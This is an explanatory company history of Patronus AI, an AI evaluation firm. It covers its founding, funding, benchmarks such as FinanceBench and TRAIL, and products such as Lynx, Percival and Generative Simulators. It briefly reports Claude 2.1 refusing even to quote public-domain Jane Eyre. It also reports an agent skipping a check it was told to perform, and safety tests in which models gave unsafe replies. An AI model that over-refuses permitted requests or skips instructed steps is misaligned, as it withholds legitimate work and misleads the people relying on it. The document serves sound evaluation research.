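# Patronus AI: founding and company history since 2023

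## The founders and the idea of an outside evaluator, 2023

Patronus AI is an American company that looks for ways AI models fail. Anand Kannappan, its chief executive, and Rebecca Qian, its chief technology officer, founded it in 2023 to test language models for businesses that wanted to use them. It has since turned to AI developers, making training data and simulated practice environments for them. The company now calls itself "a behavioral research lab for AI" in its online profile, *Research and engineering under one roof*. When the database company MongoDB (2024) revised its post on Patronus AI in October 2026, it described testing language models as Patronus AI's earlier work.

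A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that generates text in reply to a prompt, the question or instruction a user types. Its replies are not guaranteed to be true. A hallucination is an output that is false or that the documents given to the model do not support. Unsupported outputs matter a good deal to businesses. If a bank gives a model its own fee schedule and the model answers with another bank's terms, the answer is a hallucination, even if it sounds plausible. Evaluation means measuring how well a model, or a product built on it, performs against set criteria. One tool for this is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models.

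### From Meta to a company

Kannappan and Qian met while studying computer science at the University of Chicago, according to Patronus AI's *Announcing our $3M Seed Round*. The Polsky Center, the university's entrepreneurship centre, notes in *Anand Kannappan* that his degree also covered economics and statistics. Both founders later worked at Meta. Kannappan worked in Reality Labs, the virtual-reality division, on explainable machine learning, which tries to show why a model produced a given output. Qian led work on responsible language processing at Meta AI, the company's research arm.

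One of Qian's projects there was FairBERTa, a language model trained on deliberately altered text and described in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (Qian, Ross and colleagues, 2022). The team first collected 98,583 text snippets in which people had rewritten references to gender, race or age, for example changing "women like shopping" to "men like shopping". They used these to train another model, the "perturber", to make such rewrites automatically. Then they ran the perturber over a large body of training text and trained FairBERTa on the result. Models trained this way were typically fairer on the team's measures and did no worse at ordinary language tasks.

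To measure fairness in programs that sort text into categories, the team defined a "fairscore", the share of verdicts that change when only the demographic words in the input change:

$$\text{fairscore} = \frac{k}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of test texts, and $k is the number whose classification changes after the perturber rewrites them. Suppose a program sorts 1,000 restaurant reviews into positive and negative, and 40 of its classifications flip when "Sue's restaurant" becomes "Yitong's restaurant". Its fairscore is 4%, and lower is better. The product that Qian later sold worked in much the same way. It generated altered inputs by machine, ran them through a model and counted the errors. Qian and colleagues also wrote that they did not want to enable "fairwashing", in which a model passes a "simple but incomplete test" and its makers can then call it safe, a risk that applies to anyone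 who sells such tests.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022. Qian said in BigDATAwire's *AI Needs a Third-Party Benchmark. Will It Be Patronus AI?* (2023) that hallucination and bias were from then on "no longer just a research problem", because businesses would see in their own products the faults she had been seeing in the laboratory. Kannappan's younger brother, who worked in finance, told him that his employer had banned ChatGPT, and Kannappan took the ban as a sign of a major change in his field. The ban is limited evidence of demand for testing, because a financial firm might ban a chatbot for giving wrong answers or to keep employees from pasting confidential data into it, and grading the answers addresses only the first problem. Kannappan also observed that Meta, where Reality Labs had grown from 2,000 people to 20,000 during his time there, had the engineers to find and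 manage the faults of language models, while most companies adopting them did not.

BigDATAwire called the company six months old in October 2023, which puts its start around April. A timeline on the company's Patronus AI product page starts in 2022 with a phase of evaluating models on "static data sets", but that date cannot be right if the founders started the company in 2023, after ChatGPT, as they state elsewhere. The trademark application they filed on 30 June 2023, reproduced in TrademarkDir's *PATRONUS Trademark*, covers software to test and score language models and "identify where they fail".

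Where the company was founded is less certain than when. Its trademark application gave an address in Dublin, California, a town east of San Francisco Bay. Eleven weeks later it issued its launch announcement from New York, and FinSMEs' *Patronus AI Launches Out of Stealth With $3M in Seed Funding* (2023) called it "NYC-based". But a dateline need not match an office, and the FinSMEs article follows the announcement almost line by line, so it may have no other basis for the label. From 2024, the company can fairly be described as based in San Francisco. The funding announcement in AIwire's *Patronus AI Raises $17M to Detect LLM Mistakes at Scale* (2024) has a San Francisco dateline, and VentureBeat called the company "a San Francisco startup" that same month, May 2024. Patronus AI (2026) also announced its latest funding from San Francisco. However, none of these documents shows that the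 founders started the company there, and its profile names the founders and the year but no founding city.

### The product at launch

Patronus AI launched publicly on 14 September 2023, after a period of working without publicity. It had raised $3 million in a seed round, its first substantial outside investment, led by Lightspeed Venture Partners. The other investors were Factorial Capital, Amjad Masad, who runs the coding company Replit, the technology executive Gokul Rajaram, and unnamed executives and board members from Fortune 500 companies. In its launch release, Patronus AI (2023) listed Cohere, which develops its own language models, and two other AI companies, Nomic AI and Naologic, as early partners. Financial firms were to begin pilots in the following months.

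The pitch depended on how badly companies were testing at the time. AWS, Patronus AI's cloud supplier, wrote in a promotional article, *How Patronus AI helps enterprises boost their confidence in generative AI*, that large firms employed quality-assurance staff and outside consultants to write test questions by hand and grade the replies in spreadsheets. Lightspeed added in *Building With Patronus AI* (2023) that the expense led firms to test only occasionally, and that each had to invent its own standards. Both had a commercial interest in this account, but it is believable because ChatGPT was less than a year old and few businesses had ever needed to grade thousands of free-form answers.

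The platform automated three connected jobs. For example, suppose a bank wants a chatbot for its customers, and a customer asks, "What does it cost to close my one-year savings account early?" Under the bank's terms, the charge is 90 days' interest.

The platform first scores the chatbot's answer against a criterion, in this case whether the bank's terms support it. If the chatbot says early closure is free and the terms don't support that, the answer fails for hallucination. Other criteria included coherence, toxicity and the disclosure of personal information. Kannappan told AWS that customers also received a plain-language explanation of why a case had failed, sometimes with a hint on how to change the prompt. Patronus AI's *Supercharge Your AI with Smarter Evaluations*, an undated product page that describes a later version, includes a simple code sample of the check. The document supplied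 is "My name is John", the model's answer is "My name is Barry", and the software submits the pair to be scored for hallucination.

Next, the platform generates adversarial tests, which are inputs designed to make the model fail. From the savings question, it might generate one test where the customer wrongly says the bank dropped the charge last year, another that misnames the account, and a third that asks for the balance of someone else's account. A person can write a few dozen of these in a day. Automation was meant to make it possible to run dozens or hundreds of cases whenever the bank changed its model or prompt.

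Finally, the bank can put the same cases to several models and compare the failures. Patronus AI published one such comparison in 2023, testing Llama 2, Meta's freely available model, and Mistral 7B, from the French company Mistral, on legal reasoning. Mistral 7B did better, and Llama 2 answered "yes" to almost every question. Qian told BigDATAwire that a readiness to say yes suits casual conversation but is useless for legal or financial questions. The result shows why a buyer needs more than a total score. A model that always says yes is right whenever the correct answer is yes and wrong otherwise, so its score depends only on the mix of questions and doesn't measure its grasp of law.

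If the automatic grader passes the false answer about the savings account, the adversarial tests will miss failures and the comparison may favour the wrong model. The launch release didn't say how often the platform's grades agreed with those of human experts. Kannappan conceded to VentureBeat in 2024 that automated measurement is "really difficult", because a model that generates text can behave in so many ways. It is also unclear whether the platform was the first of its kind, as the company maintained. SiliconANGLE's *Automated evaluation and security platform startup Patronus AI launches* (2023) reported this only as a claim, and the following spring VentureBeat named Credo AI, Weights & Biases and Robust Intelligence as start-ups building tools for the same purpose.

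### The comparison with Moody's

Some early users called Patronus AI the "Moody's of AI", BigDATAwire reported. Moody's, a credit rating agency, grades how likely governments and companies are to repay their debts, and investors who cannot examine every borrower's books rely on its grades. A third-party evaluator has the corresponding role in AI, assessing models that it neither develops nor deploys. The founders claimed this role for themselves in *AI's Trust Architects*, a 2024 episode of the podcast Founder Real Talk hosted by one of their investors, where they spoke of creating the enterprise standard for "unbiased, independent evaluations".

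A developer that tests its own model gains from a good result. At a Stanford workshop, Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in AI auditing, described the usual practice as one in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", as quoted in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes between confirmation, in which an outside assessor checks how the developer carried out its tests, and robustness assessment, in which the assessor applies different methods. Patronus AI offered something close to the latter, running its own tests on finished models without needing to see how the developer had tested them.

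Academic benchmarks are also independent of the developer, but their questions are public. Because models train on text from the internet, a model may have been trained on the questions and answers before the test. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, trace the rise of private test-makers to this problem. Qian's solution in 2023 was to use only inputs "that the models have not seen" and to keep renewing them. This deals with contamination, but a customer who buys a score on hidden questions has to trust the seller, whereas anyone can inspect a public benchmark, find its bad questions and repeat the scoring. Patronus AI soon published part of a benchmark, FinanceBench, with questions on company finances.

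In its early years, Patronus AI had less financial incentive to inflate grades than Moody's, which earns most of its rating fees from the borrowers it rates. Patronus AI sold mainly to businesses that were choosing or using a model, and an inflated grade would hurt them. Customers have less reason to want a strict grade when they are testing their own product and want to show others the results. One customer, in a testimonial on the Patronus AI product page, valued the service for producing "reliable reports and metrics for developers and stakeholders". Customers that make models have even less reason to want a strict grade. Cohere was a partner from the first day, though it may not have paid, and the same page lists OpenAI as a customer. In 2026 the company also gained investors whom Patronus AI's *Announcing our $50M Series B* describes as "AI leaders across the labs and neolabs", people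 with a stake in the models under test.

Bansal and Maini examine a sharper form of this conflict, in which one company sells a developer training data and also ranks its models. Their example is Scale AI, a large data supplier. The web version of their paper, *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (ICLR Blogposts), simulates two such companies, with OpenAI's GPT-4o standing in for the staff of one and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the staff of the other. Each wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, the researchers trained one model on each set, and both stand-ins then judged the two models' replies to 805 new queries. GPT-4o preferred the model trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude preferred that model 39.1% of the time and the one trained on Claude's answers 60.9%. GPT-4o's choices were almost evenly split, so the experiment is better evidence that a ranking can depend on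 the judge than that every judge favours its own side. These differences arose without any attempt to cheat. Patronus AI did not yet face this conflict in 2023, because its launch product involved no sale of training data. The conflict became relevant with the company's later work for frontier labs, which train the most capable general models.

Unlike Moody's, whose grades are meant to indicate the same level of risk whoever the borrower is, Patronus AI let customers add their own criteria to its list, such as whether a chatbot kept to the brand's tone. The later product also let them write the grading code. This is sensible for a bank that wants to test how a chatbot handles savings accounts, but a pass at one bank may not mean the same as a pass at another, and a customer can leave out the tests it expects to fail.

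Patronus AI resembled a private inspector hired by a buyer before signing more than a rating agency, because its results mostly stayed with whoever had ordered the test. Moody's publishes its ratings, and much of their influence comes from lenders everywhere being able to see them. Patronus AI published a few comparisons of well-known models, but it promised customers that their proprietary data would never leave the company. A member of the public using a bank's chatbot would not learn how it had scored.

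Patronus AI has based its case for trusting its grades on research and accuracy. On its product page, the company guarantees 90% agreement between its evaluators and human ones, and reports yearly vetting by outside security firms. The guarantee has some value, but it would still allow disagreement on 1,000 of every 10,000 grades. Neither assurance shows who pays the company. Bansal and Maini propose that evaluators disclose their business ties to the developers they grade in a "Financial Incentive Statement". Patronus AI declined to name its customers to VentureBeat in May 2024. It lists OpenAI on a sales page, which is a partial disclosure, but readers of its model comparisons would have to know to look there.

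## Benchmarks and models that grade other models, late 2023 to 2024

Patronus AI began publishing research two months after its launch, partly as advertising. A bank that has never measured its chatbot's mistakes may see no need to, and a published failure rate for a well-known model like GPT-4 gives it a reason. The research also gave the company products to sell. It offers 150 questions from *FinanceBench*, its first large benchmark, free for noncommercial use and licenses the full set.

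A benchmark score covers only a fixed set of questions on one occasion. Patronus AI also built evaluator models, which are models trained or prompted to grade another model's outputs. An evaluator model needs no answer key, so it can grade every answer a product gives, including answers to questions nobody foresaw. But its grades can be wrong, since they are also a model's output.

### FinanceBench

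*FINANCEBENCH*, a November 2023 paper by Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, introduced 10,231 questions about 40 listed American companies. Each question comes with an answer and the supporting passage from a public filing, such as an annual report. Most, 7,983, ask for a figure from the accounts or a ratio calculated from them, for example Boeing's cost of goods sold in 2022. Software generated these from templates. Another 925 come from applying 25 standard analysts' questions, such as whether the company paid a dividend in the last year, to each of 37 companies. Annotators with a background in finance wrote the remaining 1,323 for a particular company and report. The team wanted clear-cut questions that would set "a minimum performance standard".

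The researchers put 50 questions of each kind to GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2 and Llama 2 in 16 set-ups and graded all 2,400 answers by hand. The set-ups differed mainly in how the model got its information. Some used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant passages in a document store and gives them to the model with the question. To find them, the software cuts the filings into passages, turns each passage and the question into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. In other set-ups, the researchers put the filing itself into the prompt.

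| What the model received | Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | GPT-4-Turbo | 9% | 3% | 88% |
| Passages from one store of all filings | GPT-4-Turbo | 19% | 13% | 68% |
| Passages from one store of all filings | Llama 2 | 19% | 70% | 11% |
| Passages from a store of the right filing only | GPT-4-Turbo | 50% | 11% | 39% |
| Passages from a store of the right filing only | Llama 2 | 41% | 54% | 5% |
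| The filing itself | Claude 2 | 76% | 21% | 3% |
| The filing itself | GPT-4-Turbo | 79% | 17% | 4% |
| Only the pages with the evidence | GPT-4-Turbo | 85% | 15% | 0% |

With the filing in the prompt, GPT-4-Turbo answered 79% of the questions correctly, although the researchers had to cut the longest filings to their first 95,000 to 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read). A score of 19% came from testing with retrieval from the shared store, where the model saw only the passages that the search had found. VentureBeat mistakenly reported in May 2024 that 19% was the best model's score after taking in an entire annual report.

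Patronus AI stressed that GPT-4-Turbo with shared retrieval "incorrectly answered or refused to answer" 81% of the questions. This is accurate, but most of those were refusals. The model answered 13% of the questions incorrectly and refused to answer 68%. Llama 2 had the same share of correct answers but was wrong 70% of the time, which is much worse for a bank because a wrong figure can pass unnoticed. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) still cites the 81% as the benchmark's main finding.

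Islam and colleagues had a reason to emphasize the shared store, since a financial firm has thousands of documents and long prompts were slow and expensive in 2023. But the score rose from 19% to 50% when the search covered only the right filing, which shows that much of the failure lay in the search, before the model could reason about finance. Putting the question before the filing instead of after it lowered GPT-4-Turbo's score to 25%. Each of these numbers therefore measures the whole set-up, including the search and the prompt order, and not only the model.

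*Enhancing Q&A with Domain-Specific Fine-Tuning and Iterative Reasoning* (2024) found nine of the 150 free questions unusable because their source documents were missing or broken, and classed 53 of the other 141 as requiring only the lookup of a single figure. Researchers have kept using the questions despite these flaws, often to study search. *AgenticRAG* (2026) chose FinanceBench because its filings are long, averaging 143 pages, and *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering* (2026) used its page references to find where retrieval fails. In September 2026, *Bad Genius* ran FinanceBench with GPT-5.4, a model several generations newer than those in the table.

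### Harmful requests and copied books

*SimpleSafetyTests* (2023) came out a few days before FinanceBench. The suite consists of 100 prompts in five areas of harm. The researchers tested 11 open-weight models and four closed ones, and several gave seriously unsafe replies. Adding an instruction to put safety first prevented some of these but not all. The team also tested five ready-made filters for grading the replies automatically, and the filters' performance varied widely.

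Patronus AI's *Introducing CopyrightCatcher, the first Copyright Detection API for LLMs* (March 2024) reported how often four language models copied text from popular books still under copyright in the United States. The company's researchers wrote 100 prompts. Half asked for the first passage of a book, and half gave an excerpt and asked the model to continue it. The researchers counted a reply as copying if it reproduced at least 100 characters word for word. GPT-4 copied on 44% of the prompts (43% elsewhere in the same post), Mistral's Mixtral on 22%, Llama 2 on 10% and Claude 2.1 on 8%.

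The 44% copying rate was for GPT-4, a closed model, although VentureBeat attributed it to "open-source LLMs". The two open models in the test, Mixtral and Llama 2, copied at half that rate or less. Every prompt invited the model to copy, so the test did not measure how often models copy in ordinary use. Patronus AI acknowledged that a reply copying 100 characters may still be legal, because American law permits some copying as fair use.

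The copying rates are not strictly comparable across models, because Claude 2.1's 8% comes from altered prompts. Claude refused every request for a book's first passage and most requests to continue a named book, so the researchers left out the titles and reworded the instruction for Claude alone. It also refused to quote the opening of *Jane Eyre*, which has long been out of copyright, so a low copying rate can partly reflect excessive refusals.

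The study brought the company coverage in the general press. Quartz reported on it the day it appeared and repeated the company's phrase about copyrighted content "at an alarmingly high rate".

### The Series A

In May 2024, Patronus AI raised $17 million in a Series A, the funding round that usually follows a seed round. This brought its total to $20 million. Glenn Solomon of the venture firm Notable Capital led the round. Lightspeed, Factorial Capital and Gokul Rajaram invested again, and Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, joined them. The company planned to hire researchers, engineers and sales staff and to build more industry benchmarks.

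Kannappan told VentureBeat that the company stood out for its "research-first approach", meaning that it trained evaluation models and published papers. The article cited FinanceBench and CopyrightCatcher as evidence that businesses needed such a product, so the research served as publicity, even though both headline figures were misreported. There is less evidence about sales, as Patronus AI described its users only as several Fortune 500 companies in the car, education, finance and software industries.

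### Lynx and HaluBench

In July 2024 the company released Lynx, a publicly downloadable model that checks answers for hallucinations, and HaluBench, a benchmark for testing such models. Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues (2024) describe both in *Lynx*. Lynx receives a question, a document and an answer. It lists its reasoning in points, then outputs PASS if the document supports the answer and FAIL if it does not.

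One item in HaluBench asks which city two skyscrapers, 750 Seventh Avenue and 101 Park Avenue, are in. Both are in New York City according to the document, but the answer to be graded is "Albany, New York". A sound grader finds both buildings in the document, compares the cities and returns FAIL. Other items are harder, such as one where the document lists a 42-yard field goal by the Kansas City Chiefs and a 41-yard one by the Rams, and the answer names the Rams as the team with the longest kick.

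Lynx checks whether the document supports an answer, not whether the answer is true. If the document had wrongly put the buildings in Albany, the same answer would pass. An answer would also pass if the search had fetched an irrelevant document and the answer agreed with it. This suits a bank that wants its chatbot to stick to the bank's own terms, but it means Lynx cannot catch the search failures that hurt models' performance on FinanceBench.

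To train Lynx, the team needed wrong answers that looked right. It had GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, slightly change correct answers from existing question sets so that the accompanying document no longer supported them. The training set had 2,400 examples, 600 from each of four sources, and half had altered answers. GPT-4o also wrote an explanation for each verdict on whether the document supported the answer. The team then trained two sizes of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to produce both the explanations and the verdicts.

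HaluBench has about 15,000 items from six sources. Ravi and colleagues gave the same instructions to Lynx and to general models and measured how often each verdict matched the label:

| Part of HaluBench | Items | GPT-4o | Lynx (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general knowledge) | 10,000 | 87.9% | 88.4% |
| RAGTruth (answers by various models) | 900 | 84.3% | 80.2% |
| FinanceBench | 1,000 | 85.3% | 81.4% |
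| DROP (reading and counting) | 1,000 | 84.3% | 86.4% |
| CovidQA (medical articles) | 1,000 | 95.0% | 97.5% |
| PubMedQA (medical abstracts) | 1,000 | 82.1% | 90.4% |
| Average of the six parts | | 86.5% | 87.4% |

The smaller Lynx averaged 82.9%, and the larger Llama 3 without the extra training averaged 80.1%, so the training helped. In its announcement, Patronus AI (2024) called Lynx more accurate than GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3. Lynx's lead over GPT-4o is less than one point, and the paper's statement that Lynx came first on every part is wrong, since GPT-4o beat it on RAGTruth and FinanceBench. The Claude 3 figures are unreliable because two different Claude models have identical scores on three of the six parts, and neither model's overall score equals the average of its parts.

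### How good a judge is Lynx?

Patronus AI built both the grader, Lynx, and the test, so the same choices shaped both, which matters even if there was no cheating. Four of the test's six parts come from sources that also supplied Lynx's training examples, including PubMedQA, where Lynx has its biggest lead. GPT-4o also generated the wrong answers in much of the training set and much of the test by the same method. On the other two parts, HaluEval and FinanceBench, which are not among the listed training sources, GPT-4o averages 86.6% and Lynx 84.9%.

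RAGTruth is the part closest to real use, because its errors are ones models made without being told to. Only 160 of its 900 answers contain hallucinations, so a grader that passed every answer would be right 82% of the time, while Lynx scored 80.2%. Success on manufactured errors does not necessarily carry over to natural ones, as Belikova and Rykov (2026) caution in *Mycelium*, a study of how researchers test hallucination detectors.

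The labels are imperfect too. When experts checked 200 items from the four parts with altered answers, they agreed with 94% of the labels. The remaining 6% is several times Lynx's lead over GPT-4o. Patronus AI did publish the model, the test, the training data and the outputs, which let outsiders check its work.

Sardana (2025) compared the larger Lynx with four other methods in *Real-Time Evaluation Models for RAG*. He excluded HaluBench's HaluEval and RAGTruth subsets because he found "prevalent annotation errors" in them. He did not score Lynx on the other four subsets because, he said, it had trained on them. (The Lynx paper's introduction lists FinanceBench among the training sources, but its section on training does not.) That left two datasets from outside HaluBench, one of difficult finance questions and one of simplified explanations, and Lynx was not among the best methods on either.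 GPT-4o mini, a cheap general model, did better than Lynx on the finance questions with only a prompt asking it to rate the answer.

There are two reasons to discount this result somewhat. Sardana counted every incorrect answer as a hallucination, a broader category than Lynx was trained to detect. And the method that did best overall belongs to Cleanlab, a competitor that hosts the study's code and published the study on its site.

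A later test used the smaller Lynx. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Diagnosis*, ran it on all of HaluBench and on a set of news summaries. They scored it by macro F1, which is harder to inflate by passing everything. For each verdict, precision $P$ is the share of the grader's uses of that verdict that are right, and recall $R$ is the share of true cases it finds. The two combine as

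$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

and macro F1 is the average of the $F_1$ for PASS and the $F_1$ for FAIL. Lynx averaged 77.3 out of 100. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons at length before answering, scored 82.6, and GPT-4.1, which does not, scored 75.4. Lynx had the best scores of any model on HaluEval and both medical parts. It did poorly on RAGTruth (60.3) and on summaries (68.4), a task its makers had left for future work.

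Liu and colleagues had built a competing detector, which averaged 79.7, but they also used Lynx to help check their own training data. Their least favorable finding for Patronus AI was that Qwen3-4B, a free general model half the size of the Lynx they tested, almost matched it. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-4B averaged 76.7, and it beat Lynx by 83.0 to 74.3 on the FinanceBench part. Training a specialized grader could give a company a considerable advantage in July 2024, but about a year later general reasoning models had removed most of that advantage. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), from Vectara, which makes a rival detector, found that trained detectors and prompted general models both still struggled to identify hallucinations accurately.

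### The Patronus API and GLIDER

In October 2024, Patronus AI launched the Patronus API, which lets a customer's software send answers to the company's evaluators and get grades back. A bank, for example, could check each of its chatbot's answers while customers were using the chatbot, whereas the 2023 product ran tests before release or after a change.

Grading live answers exposes a weakness that HaluBench hides, because about half the items in five of its six parts are hallucinations. Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 answers a day, of which 500 contain a hallucination, and the grader is right 87% of the time on good and bad answers alike. It catches 435 of the bad answers and misses 65. It also fails 1,235 of the 9,500 good ones. The share of alarms that are real is then

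$$\frac{435}{435 + 1235} \approx 26\%$$

If a bank blocked every failed answer, most of the answers it blocked would be good. Its staff could review the failed answers instead, but they would have to read 1,670 a day.

Customers could also build their own grader from a general model and a prompt. Datadog, a Patronus AI investor, did this for the hallucination detector in its monitoring product.

In December 2024, Patronus AI's researchers presented a smaller and more general grader than Lynx in *GLIDER*, short for "Grading LLM Interactions and Decisions using Explainable Ranking". Lynx applies one fixed criterion, while GLIDER can apply many, including honesty (whether a model's statements survive fact-checking) and equity (how fairly it handles questions about sharing out resources or opportunities). Businesses want to test for more than hallucination, but these grades are harder to verify.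 Anyone can check for a hallucination by reading the source document, while two careful people may disagree about whether an answer was fair.

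## Finding agents' mistakes and giving them practice, 2025

Lynx and GLIDER grade one output at a time, which is not enough to evaluate agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using software tools such as a database or a web browser. If a customer asks a bank's agent to close a savings account, the agent might find the account, read the terms, calculate the charge, pay out the balance and write to the customer. A trace is the record of an agent's steps, tool calls and results, in order.

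Suppose the agent closes the wrong person's account and then writes, "Your account is closed, and the charge was 90 days' interest." A grader comparing this message with the bank's terms could pass it, because the charge is right and the mistake shows up only in the trace.

### Why long tasks fail

Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to go wrong. If each step fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the agent repairs nothing, a task of $n$ steps fails with probability

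$$1-(1-p)^n$$

An agent with a 1% chance of error at each step has a $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%, chance of making at least one error in 100 steps. In December 2025, VentureBeat stated in a headline that agents fail 63% of the time on complex tasks. This figure is calculated, not measured, and real agents often violate both of the calculation's assumptions.

Errors tend to cluster in the same runs. An agent that misreads an account number at step two will probably go wrong at every later step that uses the number. Suppose 90% of runs have no errors, and each step in the other 10% has a 10% chance of error. The average error rate is still 1% per step, but only about 10% of runs fail.

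Agents can also notice and repair errors, for instance by repeating a failed search. If the bank's agent repairs four out of five errors, and errors are again independent, its effective error rate falls to 0.2% per step and a 100-step task fails about 18% of the time. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found at least one error in 1,890 of 2,790 runs, or 67.7%, but a run with an error can still succeed.

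Agents can recover from errors, which makes their traces harder to interpret. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that an error message may mark a harmless step that the agent retried, and that an early mistake in reasoning may have no visible effect until much later.

### Percival

Patronus AI launched Percival, a tool that finds faults in traces, in May 2025. Percival reads traces in OpenTelemetry, a common format for software logs, which divides a run into "spans", such as one call to a model or one use of a tool. It looks for 20 types of error, which Patronus AI's *Percival Overview* sorts into three groups:

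| Group | Types | Examples for the bank's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 8 | Invents a database result, or misreads a real one |
| System execution | 8 | Has the wrong password for the payment system, or waits too long for a reply |
| Planning and coordination | 4 | Forgets an earlier instruction, or looks up the same account again and again |

Customers can add errors specific to their business. Patronus AI gives the example of an agent that makes promises about a product's future features.

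Percival returns a summary, groups similar errors and scores the trace from 1 to 5 on qualities such as security and reliability. It also suggests changes that engineers can copy into the agent's prompt. Darshan Deshpande, a researcher at the company, told VentureBeat that Percival differs from a model used as a judge because it is an agent and can "keep track of all the events" in a run. For example, it could connect a wrong payment at step nine with an account number misread at step two. Percival also stores a record of which tools appeared in earlier traces and what feedback people gave.

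The most detailed customer results come from Nova AI, which uses agents to modernise companies' custom code for SAP, a widely used business software system. Nova instructed its agent to check that each piece of software it created was active before creating the next, but the agent skipped the check. Percival found the omission and suggested a firmer instruction. According to Patronus AI's *Nova AI*, Percival cut the time to debug a trace from an hour to a minute, its suggestions fixed three failures in a week, and Nova's accuracy on an internal set of tool-use tasks rose by 60%.

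Faster analysis can still be wrong, and Nova's lead AI engineer described the summaries as a "second layer of quality control" on top of his own review. The 60% accuracy gain is hard to interpret without a starting point, since it could mean a rise from 10% to 16% or from 50% to 80%. The gain also followed a week of experiments by Nova's team, so Percival's share of it is unclear. A developer at the database company Weaviate was also enthusiastic, but Patronus AI's *Weaviate* gives no measured results.

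### TRAIL

Alongside Percival, Patronus AI released TRAIL, a benchmark for fault-finding. It contains 148 traces with 841 labelled errors, sorted into the same 20 types (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025). The traces come from agents working on two existing benchmarks. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) counts 117 from GAIA, whose questions require research on the web, and 31 from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs. The TRAIL team gave the coding agent extra constraints, such as limits on output length, partly to provoke errors, so the benchmark does not show how often agents make mistakes in ordinary use.

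Formatting errors and ignored instructions make up 42% of the labelled errors. System failures are rare, but Deshpande and colleagues warn that these failures can be catastrophic because agents often struggle to recover.

Four annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging went through each trace in order. They marked where each error occurred, its type, the evidence for it and how much it mattered. Machine learning researchers then checked the labels, bringing the work to nearly two hours per trace. In a review of 63 traces, they changed between 5% and 6% of the spans. The team took this as a sign of high agreement, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who label the same trace separately, because a reviewer may accept a label that is already there.

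To score on TRAIL's main measure, a model must identify both the location and the type of an error. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 18% on the GAIA traces and 5% on the SWE-bench traces. Its headline score of 11% gives the two sets equal weight, although about four-fifths of the traces come from GAIA. Part of the difficulty was the traces' length, which kept three of the eight models from processing the full SWE-bench set. Neither the paper nor Patronus AI's *TRAIL* leaderboard lists a score for Percival, the product the benchmark helped promote.

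Scores have since risen a great deal, mostly because of a change in method. Madvil, Dym and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judge each span separately and added checks on the run as a whole:

| Model and method | GAIA traces | SWE-bench traces |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, whole trace at once | 18% | 5% |
| GPT-5.4, whole trace at once | 15% | 1% |
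| GPT-5.4, span by span with overall checks | 62% | 64% |

GPT-5.4 did no better than the older Gemini when it had to read everything at once, so the low scores of 2025 reflected both the models' abilities and how the researchers used them. These results come from Deepchecks, a company that makes evaluation tools. Madvil and colleagues also do not penalize a system for errors it misses. Their score is the share of reported errors that match a label, so a score of 62% does not mean that the system found 62% of the errors.

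No system should be expected to reach 100%, because the labels are inconsistent. In one trace, an agent repeatedly called a page-scrolling tool with invalid input. The annotators attributed the error to the tool at steps four and five, but to the model at steps six and seven.

Other tests also suggest that finding the exact fault remains hard. On a different collection of benchmarks, the method in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) placed the critical error at the right step, or up to three steps too early, in 50.2% of cases, and within five steps in either direction in 72.8%. That is accurate enough to show an engineer where to start reading, but not to correct an agent automatically while it works.

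### Generative Simulators

Percival's suggestions change an agent's instructions but not its underlying model. In December 2025, Patronus AI announced Generative Simulators, a product for training the model itself. Generative Simulators are reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated settings where an agent tries tasks and developers train it on the rewards it receives. These environments create and adjust their own tasks and rules.

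Patronus AI's *Generative Simulators* sets out the procedure, which would work roughly like this for the bank:

1. A language model writes a task, such as closing a customer's savings account.
2. It creates the surroundings by choosing the agent's tools, here an imitation account database and payment system.
3. It writes a scoring rule, for example a program that checks whether the right account is closed and the right amount has reached the customer.
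4. A second model, the overseer, rejects tasks that do not suit the agent's current ability.
5. The agent attempts the remaining tasks, and the scoring rule turns each attempt into a reward. Training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
6. The overseer studies the low-scoring attempts and writes new directions for the next round.

The "curriculum adjuster" changes the difficulty of the tasks. If the average reward reaches a set threshold, the next tasks become harder. For example, two customers might have the same name, or one might change their mind halfway through. If the average falls short, the tasks stay as they are or become simpler. This matters because an agent that always succeeds or always fails gets the same reward whatever it does, so it has little to learn from. *GenEnv*, by Guo, Yang and colleagues, also matches generated tasks to an agent's ability, and Meta's DreamGym,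 released a month before Patronus AI's announcement, adjusts difficulty as agents improve.

Agents eventually solve nearly all the tasks in a fixed benchmark, which then no longer helps to train them or tell good ones apart. A simulator can keep producing new tasks, but its scores are harder to compare over time. If an agent scores 70% two months in a row, it may have stopped improving, or the tasks may have become harder. Percival examines work that an agent has already done, often for a real product, whereas a simulator gives agents new tasks to do.

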